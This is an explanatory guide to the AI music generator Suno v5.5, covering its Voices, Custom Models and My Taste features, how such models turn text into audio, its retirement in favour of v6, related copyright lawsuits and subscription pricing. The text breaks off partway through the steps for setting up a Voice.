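# Suno v5.5: Voices, Custom Models and My Taste

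## What Suno v5.5 was and how it made a song

Suno is an online service that turns a written description into a finished song, with lyrics, singing and instruments. Four former colleagues from the financial technology firm Kensho founded the company, also called Suno, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. The product started as a bot on the chat platform Discord in mid-2023 and moved to a website that December (Tianshi, *Suno*, 2026). The service had more than 2 million paying subscribers by February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and the company says more than 100 million people have used it.

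Suno v5.5 was a model, the trained software that produces the audio. Suno released it on 26 March 2026. The company launched v6 on 9 September 2026 and retired every earlier model, so users can no longer select v5.5. Songs made with the old models stay in users' libraries unchanged, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*. The three personalization features introduced with v5.5 now run on the v6 family.

### The release in March 2026

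Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, announced v5.5 on the company's blog. In the post, *Suno v5.5* (2026), he called it "our best and most expressive model yet" and presented three features alongside it. Voices let users record or upload their own singing and generate songs in that voice. Custom Models let them tune v5.5 to music they had made themselves. Each subscriber could have up to three custom models, and each model needed at least six uploaded tracks, according to Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026). My Taste built a profile of the genres and moods that a user kept returning to. Subscribers to the two paid plans, Pro and Premier, got all three features, while other users got only My Taste.

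Both of Suno's notices are dated Thursday 26 March. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* gives the release date as Friday 27 March. Suno's own date is more likely to be right.

Free users made songs with v4.5-all rather than v5.5. TechRadar's *Suno just replaced its free AI music model with v4.5-all* describes v4.5-all as a slightly less powerful variant of the v4.5 that paying users had received earlier in 2025. According to Tianshi, it was still the free default in May 2026, when paying users could choose among v5.5 and several older models. Suno's *What's New* lists an update between v5.5 and v6 that brought Voices to Suno's phone apps and let people on the free plan try it.

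Suno promised richer arrangements, sharper vocals and more dynamic audio in every genre, but neither launch notice includes a measurement to support this. The company does test its models against each other. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman said that listeners might prefer a new model to an old one by 10 or 15 percent, but that such margins are poor predictors of how much users take to it. Even a published margin, then, might not have shown how much users would like v5.5.

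### From v3 to v5.5

The first music model on Suno's list, v2, came out in the fall of 2023 and made songs of up to 80 seconds. The table follows Suno's published model timeline and adds v5.5 from the launch notices.

| Version | Released | What changed, by Suno's account |
|---|---|---|
| v3 | Spring 2024 | Songs of up to 2 minutes in one go |
| v3.5 | Summer 2024 | Up to 4 minutes in one go; better song structure |
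| v4 | November 2024 | Better vocals |
| v4.5 | May 2025 | Up to 8 minutes in one go; closer adherence to the request |
| v4.5+ | July 2025 | Tools for adding vocals or an instrumental part |
| v5 | September 2025 | Better audio quality; more authentic vocals |
| v5.5 | March 2026 | Richer arrangements; Voices, Custom Models, My Taste |

Shulman told Sequoia Capital that his researchers work on improvements continuously and that the point at which they call the work v5.5 is "almost an arbitrary cutoff", chosen partly to keep releases regular. The ".5" is therefore weak evidence of how much changed inside the model.

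Before Voices, the nearest thing to a reusable singer on Suno was a Persona. A user could save what Saadeddine's *Introducing Personas* called the essence of a finished song (its vocals, energy and atmosphere) and apply it to new lyrics. This addressed a common complaint, also raised in Tom's Guide's *Suno launches Personas*, that it was very hard to keep tracks consistent with one another. According to Suno's *What are Personas?*, choosing a Persona also filled in the style description automatically, and other users could see and use a Persona unless its maker switched it to private. Whittaker's *Suno AI Personas Update (Dec 2025)* reports that Suno updated the feature in December 2025 to keep vocals more consistent from song to song.

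Suno's *What's New in v5.5* presents Voices as "the next step from Personas". The main difference is that a Voice starts from a recording of the user, while a Persona started from a song already on Suno, whose singer was normally synthetic. Unlike Personas, Voices were also private by default.

### How text becomes sound

Suno has not published the design of v5.5. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists Suno's models from v3 to v6 under "undisclosed architecture". Shulman has described some of the principles in interviews, and an open model can illustrate the rest. *HeartMuLa* (2026) describes one that turns lyrics and a style description into songs of up to six minutes. Its makers call the results "Suno-level", but similar songs are not evidence that v5.5 had the same design. The numbers below are for HeartMuLa unless attributed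 to Suno.

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. At the rate Shulman gives, 48,000 samples a second, a stereo song of three and a half minutes contains about 20 million numbers, far too many to predict one by one. Suno's founders at first calculated that generating good music would take roughly 100 times more computing power than they could use. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the calculation was right, but that a way to compress audio very efficiently made the project feasible.

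The program that compresses the sound is called a codec. HeartMuLa's codec divides the sound into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, or tokens, each picked from its own table of 8,192 entries. Let e be the list of numbers that describes one frame. The codec finds the entry c₁ in the first table that is nearest to e and subtracts it from e. It then finds the entry c₂ in the second table that is nearest to the remainder, e − c₁, and so on through all eight tables. The sum c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈ then stands in for e. Modrzejewski and colleagues liken this process to a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections. At 100 tokens a second, the three-and-a-half-minute song shrinks from 20 million numbers to 21,000 tokens.

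The codec loses some of the sound. *HeartMuLa* tested this by passing real songs through the codec and back. A program that transcribes lyrics then got 26% of the words wrong, compared with 14% on the original recordings. An automatic comparison of the voices before and after scored 0.90, on a scale where identical voices score 1. Shulman's remarks about compression suggest that v5.5 had a bottleneck of this kind. If it did, a user's own voice had to pass through it too.

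Next comes the generator proper, which produces tokens in order, much as a chatbot produces words. HeartMuLa splits the job between two networks. A large one, with 3 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), looks at all the frames so far and predicts the first token of the next frame, which carries the coarse musical content. A network a tenth of that size fills in the seven tokens of detail. Written out, the probability of a frame is

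p(frame) = p(token 1 | earlier frames, request) × p(token 2 | token 1, earlier frames, request) × … × p(token 8 | tokens 1 to 7, earlier frames, request)

The division saves a lot of computation because the large network runs only once per frame, or 2,625 times for the whole song. At each step the software draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same request diverge. This is probably why Suno can produce two different songs from one request.

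The "request" in that formula is everything the user supplies, converted to numbers and placed before the first frame. HeartMuLa takes lyrics with section labels, short style tags, and optionally a sample of existing music. During training, its developers included a genre tag with probability 0.95, a mood tag with probability 0.325 and a topic tag with probability 0.1, because they thought genre had more influence on the music. Suno has published no such figures, but the example suggests why leaving out the genre might hurt the result more than leaving out the mood. HeartMuLa reduces the music sample to a summary of style that omits the singer's timbre, because its developers did not want to release a model that can copy a voice. Voices offers that ability, so the open model is not a guide to how Suno's model handles this part of the request.

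To turn tokens back into sound, HeartMuLa starts with random noise and uses the tokens to reshape it, in ten steps, into a fuller description of the audio. A decoder then converts that description into 48,000 samples a second for each stereo channel. The reshaping technique is called flow matching. It is closely related to diffusion, which many image generators use and which refines a whole excerpt at once over repeated passes.

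Diffusion was also the main alternative that Suno rejected. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the company chose autoregression, which generates one token after another, because it wanted complete songs that tell a story, and that it accepted duller audio in exchange. For a long time, he said, every competitor sounded crisper. The trade-off looks less stark now. Modrzejewski and colleagues list an open flow-matching system from 2025, DiffRhythm, that makes songs of 4 minutes 45 seconds. They also report that the only comparison to hold data and architecture fixed found no overall winner. Many recent song generators, including HeartMuLa, use one method for the order of events and the other for acoustic detail. It is not publicly known whether v5.5 did this.

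Shulman's other principle was to give the model no musical theory. He argued that a model that works with the twelve notes of Western music can produce only those notes, and that one with a fixed list of instruments can't produce any others. Suno's model therefore handles everything as sound, with no built-in division between singer and band. Shulman describes this as working on the raw sound wave, but he also credits compression with making the project possible, so he seems to mean that Suno skipped notes and scores. One of Suno's own tutorials, Minvielle's *How to Make a Song with Suno*, describes the process differently, with the model first constructing melody, harmony and instrumentation and then synthesizing vocals. Shulman is the better authority on the design, and the tutorial is probably a simplification for beginners.

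A last round of training adjusts the model to what people like. HeartMuLa was trained on pairs of songs for the same request, one better than the other, to make the better one more probable relative to an earlier copy of the model. Automatic scores for style match, clear pronunciation and audio quality determined which song was better. Suno relies on its users, whom it has long asked to give songs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At one point it offered free credits for rating other people's clips. Shulman regards this data as a bigger advantage than model size, and says Suno's models are fairly small. This kind of training presumably moves the model toward what Suno's users like as a group, which leaves room for features that adapt it to one person.

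### One request, from the Style field to two songs

In April 2026, Suno's Create page offered subscribers two forms. Simple mode had one box for a description. Shulman explained that if a user asked for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, Suno had language models write lyrics about the trip and expanded "'90s hip-hop" into fuller cues about genre and style before the music model ran. The more detailed form, which Suno's help pages call Custom mode and Minvielle calls Advanced mode, let users write the lyrics and style cues themselves.

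In the detailed form, the subscriber chose v5.5 from the model menu and entered lyrics or asked Suno to write them. Labels in square brackets, such as Verse, Chorus and Bridge, marked the sections. The Style field took a description of genre, mood, instruments and vocals. Minvielle's example for a song like this one asks for contemporary R&B at 92 beats per minute in F minor, with a warm male lead, female backing vocals, electric piano and deep bass. Someone who had typed only "sad R&B" could press the Magic Wand to expand this into a detailed description. Suno had introduced a similar helper with v4.5 (*Introducing v4.5*, 2025). Paying users could also name styles or instruments to exclude.

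The user could then adjust sliders, which Suno's *How to Use* covers briefly. Weirdness ran from "Safe" to "Chaos", with 50% as the normal setting. Style Influence set how closely the song kept to the Style field. If the user supplied audio, a third slider, Audio Influence, set how closely the song followed it. Suno has not explained what the sliders do inside the model. One common technique that would suit Style Influence is to make one prediction with the description and another without it, then exaggerate the difference. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that stronger settings of this technique make the output follow the description more closely but reduce variety. If Suno uses it, pushing the slider to the top should make the two songs more alike.

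Pressing Create generated two songs for 10 credits, the unit in which Suno charges. The price is the same in v6, although Suno warns that a request with many images or videos costs more. The subscriber could keep one song, extend it, rewrite a section, or change the wording and try again.

Suno v5.5 produced each song as a single mix because Shulman's design handled everything as one sound, with no separate vocal track. Anyone who wanted the vocal alone needed stem extraction, which separates a finished recording into parts such as the voice and the drums. When v5.5 came out, Suno's tool could split a song into as many as 12 stems. Before v6 replaced v5.5, the company added a version for Premier subscribers that picks from a list of nearly 100 instruments.

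The three new features affected different parts of this process. Voices changed the singer, probably by adding the user's recording to the request alongside the lyrics and style, which left the model unaltered. Custom Models changed the generator. Suno trained v5.5 further on the user's tracks (fine-tuning), so the same lyrics and Style field could yield different music. My Taste changed the text, because Suno applied the profile when the user pressed the Magic Wand, before any music existed. Suno has published the training step for Custom Models and the role of the Magic Wand, but the account of Voices is inferred from open systems such as SongGen, which accept a voice sample as input. My Taste cannot have depended on v5.5, even though Suno's release note credits that model with powering all three features. Free users had My Taste from the first day, while their songs still came from v4.5-all.

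## Why v6 replaced v5.5 and what carried over

Before v5.5 existed, Suno had promised to retire its models. Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, the three major record companies, sued Suno in Boston in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025 and became a licensing partner. Under the settlement, Suno committed to launch more advanced, licensed models and retire its existing ones, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

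Suno released v5.5 four months later. In the announcement, it mentioned future models built with the music industry. Suno describes the v6 models as the first it released in such a partnership, so v5.5 was not one of them. When users made Custom Models in March, Suno probably already planned to withdraw the software they were building on.

Suno then added two more partners, first the music company BMG and then Believe, which owns the distribution service TuneCore. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) places the BMG deal between the Warner settlement and September 2026. Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno in April, according to Axios. Suno's post about the Believe partnership is dated 8 September, the day before v6 came out.

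On 10 August, Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that the company would retire all earlier models when the new ones launched, that users would keep their libraries, and that download limits would start on 3 September. The notice called the new models Suno's best "on every metric we've ever measured" but gave no metrics. Shulman's launch post, *Introducing v6* (2026), followed on 9 September. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno would retire the old models on launch day.

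Suno's promise to Warner is the most likely reason it retired v5.5. Better quality alone doesn't explain the decision, because Suno had kept several older models available alongside v5.5 and could have kept v5.5 alongside v6. Suno presented the change as an upgrade, and neither the August notice nor Shulman's post mentions the settlement.

### The three v6 models

Paying subscribers can choose between v6 and v6-wild, and everyone gets v6-mini. Suno describes v6 as the reliable model, for users who know what they want, and v6-wild as less predictable and more varied. The v6-mini model is lighter and faster. According to Suno's *What's new in v6?*, all three can make songs up to 8 minutes long, the same limit as v4.5.

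The bigger change for v5.5 users is that, in Simple mode, they can describe what they want in ordinary language and v6 chooses the operation. Previously, they had to choose the right tool to extend, cover or remix a song. Users can now ask for a gospel choir on the chorus of a finished song, change one word of the lyrics, or combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another. Requests can also include images and video.

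In his post, Shulman calls v6 faster, more expressive and higher in quality, again without giving measurements. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026) reports that Suno told users on Instagram that v6 stems have less bleeding (traces of one part in another's stem) and that v6 keeps more strictly to a requested musical key. Users can check these two claims on their own songs.

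### What Suno trained the old and new models on

Most public information about the older models' training came out in court, and little of it mentions v5.5 by name. In its first answer to the record companies, Suno referred to "tens of millions of recordings", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. After gaining access to the training data, the companies said it contained "millions" of their own recordings. Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. A data breach that became public in July 2026 also exposed source code showing which platforms Suno had scraped, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android* (2026).

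Brody told Axios that Suno had built v6 from scratch and trained it on music licensed from Warner and user data from Suno's own service. Suno was only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* lists BMG's catalogue as part of the training data, but Suno also told Music Business Worldwide that it had only begun to add BMG's music, so the licensed music was probably mostly Warner's at launch. Warner chose which music to provide. Brody said that v6 used no data from Universal or Sony, and that its data differed from that of "the previous models", which seems to include v5.5.

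Suno says "user data" means preference data, not audio that people upload, although its terms of service allow it to train on uploads too. Suno learns from signs of which of the two songs in each generation the user preferred.

Constantin complains that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used, how much music they supplied or how it trained the model. Brody's interviews identify Warner as the main source, but the other details still depend on the word of Suno and its partners.

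Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be Suno's best model without Universal's and Sony's recordings. He replied that much of the improvement comes from research, model design and tuning to users' preferences. This fits Shulman's view that preference data is a bigger advantage than model size. It also means that v6 is not completely independent of Suno's earlier models. Axios reports that Suno carried over technical lessons and what it had learned about users' preferences, and users presumably expressed many of those preferences by choosing between songs that the disputed models had made.

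### The GEMA ruling in Munich

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA in a case over how Suno trained its earlier models. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model and six works, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The court did not examine v5.5 or v6.

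GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same request until the output resembled the original. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 attempts and "Big in Japan" took 124, while the other four works took 4 to 14. The judges compared the music without an expert witness and concluded that the model had memorized the works. Lyrics don't determine a melody, so a close match is hard to attribute to chance, even if it appears only once in 176 tries.

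Suno's model contains probabilities and not audio files, so the court had to decide whether memorization counts as copying. The court held that it does, and compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. It found that Suno had made a copy in Germany because it kept the model on servers there. By contrast, the High Court of England and Wales found in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training images.

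According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that German copyright law did not cover its use of the works, or else that the exception for text and data mining applied. This exception permits copying to analyse data for patterns. The court found that storing the songs inside the model goes beyond analysis, and that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings because it had circumvented YouTube's protection against downloading.

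The court applied American law to the training because it took place in the United States. It rejected fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. American judges had accepted fair use for training by Anthropic and Meta, but the Munich court considered those cases different because neither involved recognizable copies in the output.

The judgment is narrower than GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* suggests, which presents it as confirmation that AI providers must pay for licences. The court noted that not all models memorize their training data, and it dismissed some of GEMA's claims. It rejected the claim based on the right of "making available" because a song that may need 176 requests is not available whenever a user wants it. It upheld a broader right of communication to the public instead. CMS's summary lists the making-available right as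 infringed, but PPC Land's account is more likely to be correct because it follows the full judgment in more detail.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. Suno must also disclose revenue and pay damages for some of the works. The judgment is not final, and in August Suno said it was considering an appeal. The judgment probably did not cause Suno to retire v5.5, since Suno had made its promise to Warner eight months earlier.

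New training data may not settle claims of this kind. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) points out that GEMA sued over the compositions, not the recordings. The two often have different owners, so a licence for one does not necessarily cover the other.

### The Universal and Sony lawsuits

American courts have not yet decided whether Suno's training was lawful. Universal and Sony continued the 2024 suit, which lists 560 recordings, after Warner settled. Suno's main defence is fair use. Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process the public never sees, to make a new product, and it accuses the labels of using copyright to extend a monopoly over music (summarized in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). The labels argue, among other things, that Suno's songs dilute the market for theirs.

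UMG and Sony do not currently allege that Suno's songs themselves infringe their copyrights, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026). Recognizable copies in the output were central to the Munich court's rejection of fair use, so the German ruling is a weak guide to what will happen in Boston.

The companies also object to how Suno obtained the recordings. They say Suno broke the law by bypassing what they call a "rolling cipher", which YouTube uses to conceal the address of each media file. Suno replies that the law forbids bypassing controls on access, not on copying, and that anyone can play a YouTube video. On 18 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed the companies to add this claim. He called it plausible but said the outcome would depend on evidence about how the cipher and the downloading tools work.

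On the same day, Saylor refused to let the companies add 61,026 more recordings because this would delay a decision on fair use, and he suggested a separate suit instead. They filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, Suno could owe about $9 billion in damages in the second suit, compared with $84 million in the first. The actual awards could be far smaller.

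The second suit also concerns v6. The companies argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). Suno replied that it trained v6 on licensed content, users' creations and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). "Users' creations" sounds broader than the preference data Suno described elsewhere. If it includes songs generated by the older models, Universal's and Sony's recordings could have indirectly influenced v6. That is speculation, though, and even if true, it wouldn't settle whether such influence infringes copyright.

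In the latest reported step, on 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. He had said in August that a parallel case could wait for that ruling. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) adds that Saylor also reset the first case's schedule on 30 October, and motions that could decide the case are now due on 22 June 2027. A ruling on fair use looks unlikely before the second half of 2027.

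In a separate class action about identity rather than copyright, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists sued on 1 September, alleging that Suno exploits their names and likenesses. Another 16 plaintiffs joined on 24 November, and the complaint now also covers v6, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new complaint, so the denial is probably weak evidence of who will win.

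None of these cases is likely to bring v5.5 back. Even if Suno wins on fair use, it will still have its agreement with Warner.

### What v5.5 users kept and lost

The middle column of the table follows Suno's v6 FAQ and, for Voices and My Taste, Blake Crosley's *Suno Guide*. The last column is inferred from how the features probably work.

| What the user had | What Suno did | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
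| Finished songs | Left them unchanged in the library | They sound as they did before |
| Songs to extend or rework | Moved all new work to v6 | New passages may not match the old ones |
| Voices | Kept the feature | The same recording may give a somewhat different singer |
| Custom Models | Moved them to v6 automatically | The style should be similar, but details may change |
| My Taste | Kept the feature | Little change, because it works on text |
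| The v5.5 model | Retired it | No new songs with exactly its sound |

Users can still play, share, remaster and cover their old songs. Remasters and covers are new versions made by v6, so the original remains the only example of how v5.5 handled a song.

Suno upgraded Custom Models without requiring any action from users, but it can't have simply transferred them. It built v6 from scratch, so the fine-tuning adjustments made to v5.5 would not work in it. Presumably the company fine-tuned v6 on the tracks each user had already uploaded, though it has not published the method. Each upgraded model would then have learned from the same tracks as before but started from a different base model. Users may want to listen to a few results before relying on it for an unfinished album.

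A user who liked v5.5's sound could press Create again and get another song of the same general character, although v5.5 could not reliably make the same song twice. This is no longer possible, and an old style description may give quite different results on v6.

Suno's FAQ links to a video tutorial for people who preferred an older model. Blake Crosley reports that the tutorial starts them on v6-wild and the new Variety slider, and that its stated aim is not to make v6 behave exactly like an older model. The slider varies the results by changing the user's style description. This advice suits people who miss an older model's surprises.

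Someone trying to match a particular v5.5 song probably needs v6 rather than v6-wild, the original style description, and Variety at 0, which Suno recommends for full control of the style cues. Covering the old song may get closer than starting again from text. For covers that should stay near the original, Suno suggests Max Mode, which costs extra credits. According to Blake Crosley, Suno has not published guidance on how v6 treats bracketed labels in lyrics, so it makes sense to try an old lyric sheet in one ordinary generation before paying for Max Mode.

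## Choosing a feature and a plan

Many songs need none of the three features. The user's own voice adds little to a one-off birthday song, an instrumental or a demo for another artist to sing, and someone trying a genre for the first time has no songs in that genre to train a Custom Model on. A careful description of the song is a sensible place to start because it costs nothing extra.

### When a plain prompt is enough

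Blake Crosley, who generated thousands of tracks on v5.5 and earlier models, compared a vague entry in the Style field with a precise one. "Rock, energetic" produced generic pop-rock, and no two of the ten results sounded related. A six-part description of garage rock, which specified distorted bass, shouted male vocals and lo-fi production, produced ten results with the same recognizable character, though the melodies and arrangements varied. Crosley recommends four to seven descriptors, because longer lists tended to produce muddy-sounding tracks.

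This test relied on one person listening to songs from older models. Repeating it on v6 with ten songs per description would cost 100 credits. A user whose songs sound unrelated to one another should probably try this before training a Custom Model.

If the songs are consistent but bland, paying users can switch to v6-wild at no extra charge. Roo Knows, a newsletter whose publisher sells Suno prompt packs, reports Brody's explanation that tuning a model to average taste pulls its songs toward pop. Suno tuned v6-wild less toward average taste. The newsletter also mentions a reviewer who found about half of v6-wild's songs unusable. If that is typical, a usable v6-wild song costs about twice the listed price.

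### Matching the feature to the need

The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, which he then finishes with his producers. These demos don't require Voices, since any suitable singer will do. Voices is more useful when it matters who is singing. A singer might want to hear how a song suits them before booking a studio, or play a band a demo in their own voice. But the demo is weak evidence that the song is within the singer's range, because the model may produce notes the singer can't. Suno restricts Voices by age and location.

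Custom Models suit a producer who has at least six finished tracks in one style and wants more music like them. Blake Crosley advises against mixing unrelated genres in one model, so a producer who makes both ambient music and drum and bass would do better to train two models, using two of the three slots. A producer with fewer than six tracks can start a song from a detailed description or a single upload. Someone who only wants a new version of one existing track can make a cover.

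A casual user who wants better style descriptions needs only My Taste and the Magic Wand. Both are free and require no upload, so there is no reason to buy a subscription just for better descriptions. Because My Taste depends on the user's history, a newcomer's first descriptions probably reflect what they typed more than what Suno has learned about them.

Combining a Custom Model with a Voice makes most sense for a singer-songwriter with a recorded catalogue. The Custom Model would supply the style of the arrangements and the Voice the vocals. It helps to get the arrangements right first with an ordinary synthetic singer, because when a song uses both features, it is hard to tell which one caused a fault.

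My Taste is less clearly suited to use with a Custom Model. A techno producer who often listens to folk songs on Suno may find folk elements in the Magic Wand's descriptions. When using a Custom Model, that producer can avoid this by writing the Style field by hand.

### What the plans include

The table follows Suno's pricing page as Blake Crosley read it on 25 November 2026. Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026), based on the same page four days earlier, gives the same monthly prices and Platinum allowances. Suno's *Current Models* confirms which models free and paying users get, and Suno's August notice confirms the download limits for Pro and Premier. Prices exclude tax and temporary discounts.

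| | Free | Pro | Premier | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $10 | $30 | $120 |
| Monthly price if billed yearly | n/a | $8 | $24 | $100 |
| Song credits | 50 a day | 2,500 a month | 10,000 a month | 15,000 a month |
| Models | v6-mini | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini |
| Voices | Unclear; perhaps a trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom Models | No | Up to 3 | Up to 3, shareable | Up to 3, shareable |
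| My Taste | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Song downloads | A few trial downloads | 20 a month | 60 a month; no limit from Studio | 120 a month; no limit from Studio |
| Access when v5.5 launched | v4.5-all; My Taste only | v5.5; all three features | v5.5; all three features | Plan did not exist |

Pro is the cheapest plan that includes all three features, and nothing in Suno's descriptions suggests that they work better on more expensive plans. Premier offers four times as many credits, adds a browser-based music workstation called Suno Studio, and lets a subscriber share each Custom Model with up to ten people. Roo Knows states that users can't share these models, but that has been out of date since Suno introduced sharing in October.

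Platinum mainly adds 20,000 visual credits a month, which are for images and video and are separate from song credits. Brody's *Introducing Visuals* (2026), published on 17 November, announced the tool that uses them. A subscriber who only makes songs would pay $90 a month more than on Premier for 5,000 extra song credits and 60 extra downloads.

The prices and credits of Pro and Premier have not changed since v5.5. Suno's *Spring Sale* and Suno's *Start making music for free*, two versions of the plan page from that period, show the same yearly rates and monthly credits as the table. However, both plans lost unlimited downloads on 3 September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

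### Can free users try Voices?

Suno's pages give conflicting information about whether the Free plan includes Voices. In its release note of 7 August 2026, Suno described Voices as "now available to try on free plans" and added that paid plans allow users to do more. Music Business Worldwide reported at the time that free users would get a limited version before Suno prompted them to upgrade, while Pro and Premier subscribers kept unlimited use. But the pricing table that Blake Crosley read on 25 November listed Voices as "Not included" on the Free plan.

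Suno may have ended the trial, perhaps when it moved free users to v6-mini in September. Both pages may also be right, because Suno's pricing page seems to leave out trials. In August the pricing page listed no monthly song downloads for free users, although they could make up to seven trial downloads. "Not included" could likewise mean that free users have no continuing access to Voices.

The quickest way to check whether a free account includes Voices is to look for it in the Create form. Even if it is there, a free user would presumably hear the Voice through v6-mini, so a disappointing result would not show how it sounds on v6. Anyone planning a project around their own voice should budget for Pro.

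### How the download limits work

A user who only wants to play songs on Suno or share links to them can ignore the download limits. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, each song uses one download, whatever the format. Downloading the song again or downloading its stems doesn't use another, and failed attempts don't count. Unused downloads expire at the end of the billing month.

The limits also cover songs made before September. A Pro subscriber would need five months to download 100 unsaved v5.5 songs, and a Premier subscriber would need two. Cancelling returns an account to the free limits, so subscribers should download the songs they need first. Free accounts opened before 3 September have up to seven trial downloads in total. According to Blake Crosley, newer accounts "may occasionally receive" some. Trial downloads carry no commercial rights.

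Some subscribers had paid for a year of unlimited downloads before Suno announced the change. The FAQ's only suggestion for them is that they can cancel. Suno's terms also forbid getting around the limits by recording a song as it plays or extracting it from the stream.

Suno sets no download limit for Premier subscribers who use Studio, which it describes as a professional tool for working with stems and samples. For a producer who finishes songs in other software, this may be a better reason to choose Premier than its 60 ordinary downloads. A Pro subscriber can download the stems of 20 songs a month.

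Suno also sells extra downloads. Roo Knows puts the price at $2.99 each, with no bulk discount, and calculates that Premier becomes cheaper than Pro at 27 downloaded songs a month. With yearly billing, the threshold falls to 26. By the same method, Platinum becomes cheaper than Premier at 91 songs a month, but only for someone who can't use the Studio exception. Few people making their own music will reach either threshold.

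### A budget for a 12-song album

The main unknown is how many attempts each song takes. Blake Crosley typically spent 50 to 100 credits on a polished track with v5.5 and earlier models, including revisions and extensions. At the top of that range, 12 songs cost 1,200 credits. Roo Knows reports that training a Custom Model costs another 100. Blake Crosley's table of credit charges, compiled mainly from Suno's help pages, has no entry for this, so it is worth checking the price on screen before pressing the button. The total is

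12 × credits per finished song + 100 for the Custom Model

| Credits per finished song | Total for the album | Left from Pro's 2,500 | Downloads used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 700 | 1,800 | 12 of 20 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 12 of 20 |
| 200 | 2,500 | 0 | 12 of 20 |

At 100 credits a song, the album uses just over half of one month's credits, so one $10 payment could cover it. If every song needs twice as many attempts, the album uses the whole monthly allowance of 2,500 credits. It still uses only 12 downloads, because Suno counts only the songs the user saves.

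A beginner can realistically expect to need twice as many attempts, since the range comes from a very experienced user. With plain-language edits, v6 may take fewer attempts than v5.5, but no comparable figures are available yet.

A user may run out of time before running out of credits. Spending 200 credits a song entirely on ordinary generations would produce 480 versions to compare. At three and a half minutes each, playing them all once would take 28 hours.

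Two extras could push the album over the limit:

- **Stems.** Automatic stem extraction costs 50 credits a song, or 600 for the album. This would bring the middle estimate to 1,900 credits and the highest to 3,100.
- **Max Mode.** Suno recommends this setting for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping vocals and style consistent, which describes most albums. Suno hasn't published the price, but Roo Knows reports that it doubles the cost of a generation. Using it throughout would therefore cost as much as doubling the attempts. Using it only for the last generation of each song would add about 120 credits.

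A Pro subscriber who runs out of credits gets 50 a day from the following day until the next billing date, according to Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?*. These daily credits don't accumulate, so covering a shortfall of 600 would take 12 days of using all 50. The subscriber can also buy more credits, which Suno's App Store listing from the v5.5 period prices at $4 for 500 and $8 for 1,000. Each credit costs twice as much as in a monthly Pro subscription, but buying extra is still cheaper than moving to Premier for one album. Purchased credits don't expire, although using them requires an active subscription.

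The newsletter Roo Knows looks at the same allowances and concludes instead that Max Mode is close to free for most subscribers. Twenty downloaded songs account for only 100 credits at the basic rate of five credits a song, so it calculates that 96% of Pro's credits can only produce drafts. The arithmetic is correct, but users need those drafts to arrive at a song worth keeping. If each finished song takes 100 credits, 20 downloads would take 2,000, or 80% of the allowance. With Max Mode on throughout, they would take 4,000, and the subscriber would run out of credits after 12 songs.

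## Recording a voice and singing with it

A user can record their voice once and then use it on any song they generate. Whittaker explains in *How to Change Voices in Suno (and Use Your Own)* that Suno generates a new vocal resembling the user, rather than cleaning up the recording and placing it in the song. To have their actual performance on a track, with its own timing and breaths, the user still has to record it and mix it in.

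### Setting up a Voice

These steps follow Suno's *Voices*, a help page from the v5.5 period:

1. On the Create page, press Add Voice. If a Try Now button appears, it opens the same dialog.
2. Pick a saved Voice from the list, or press Create Voice to make a new one.
3. Choose the source: a live recording, an audio file, or a song in your Suno library that already contains your voice.
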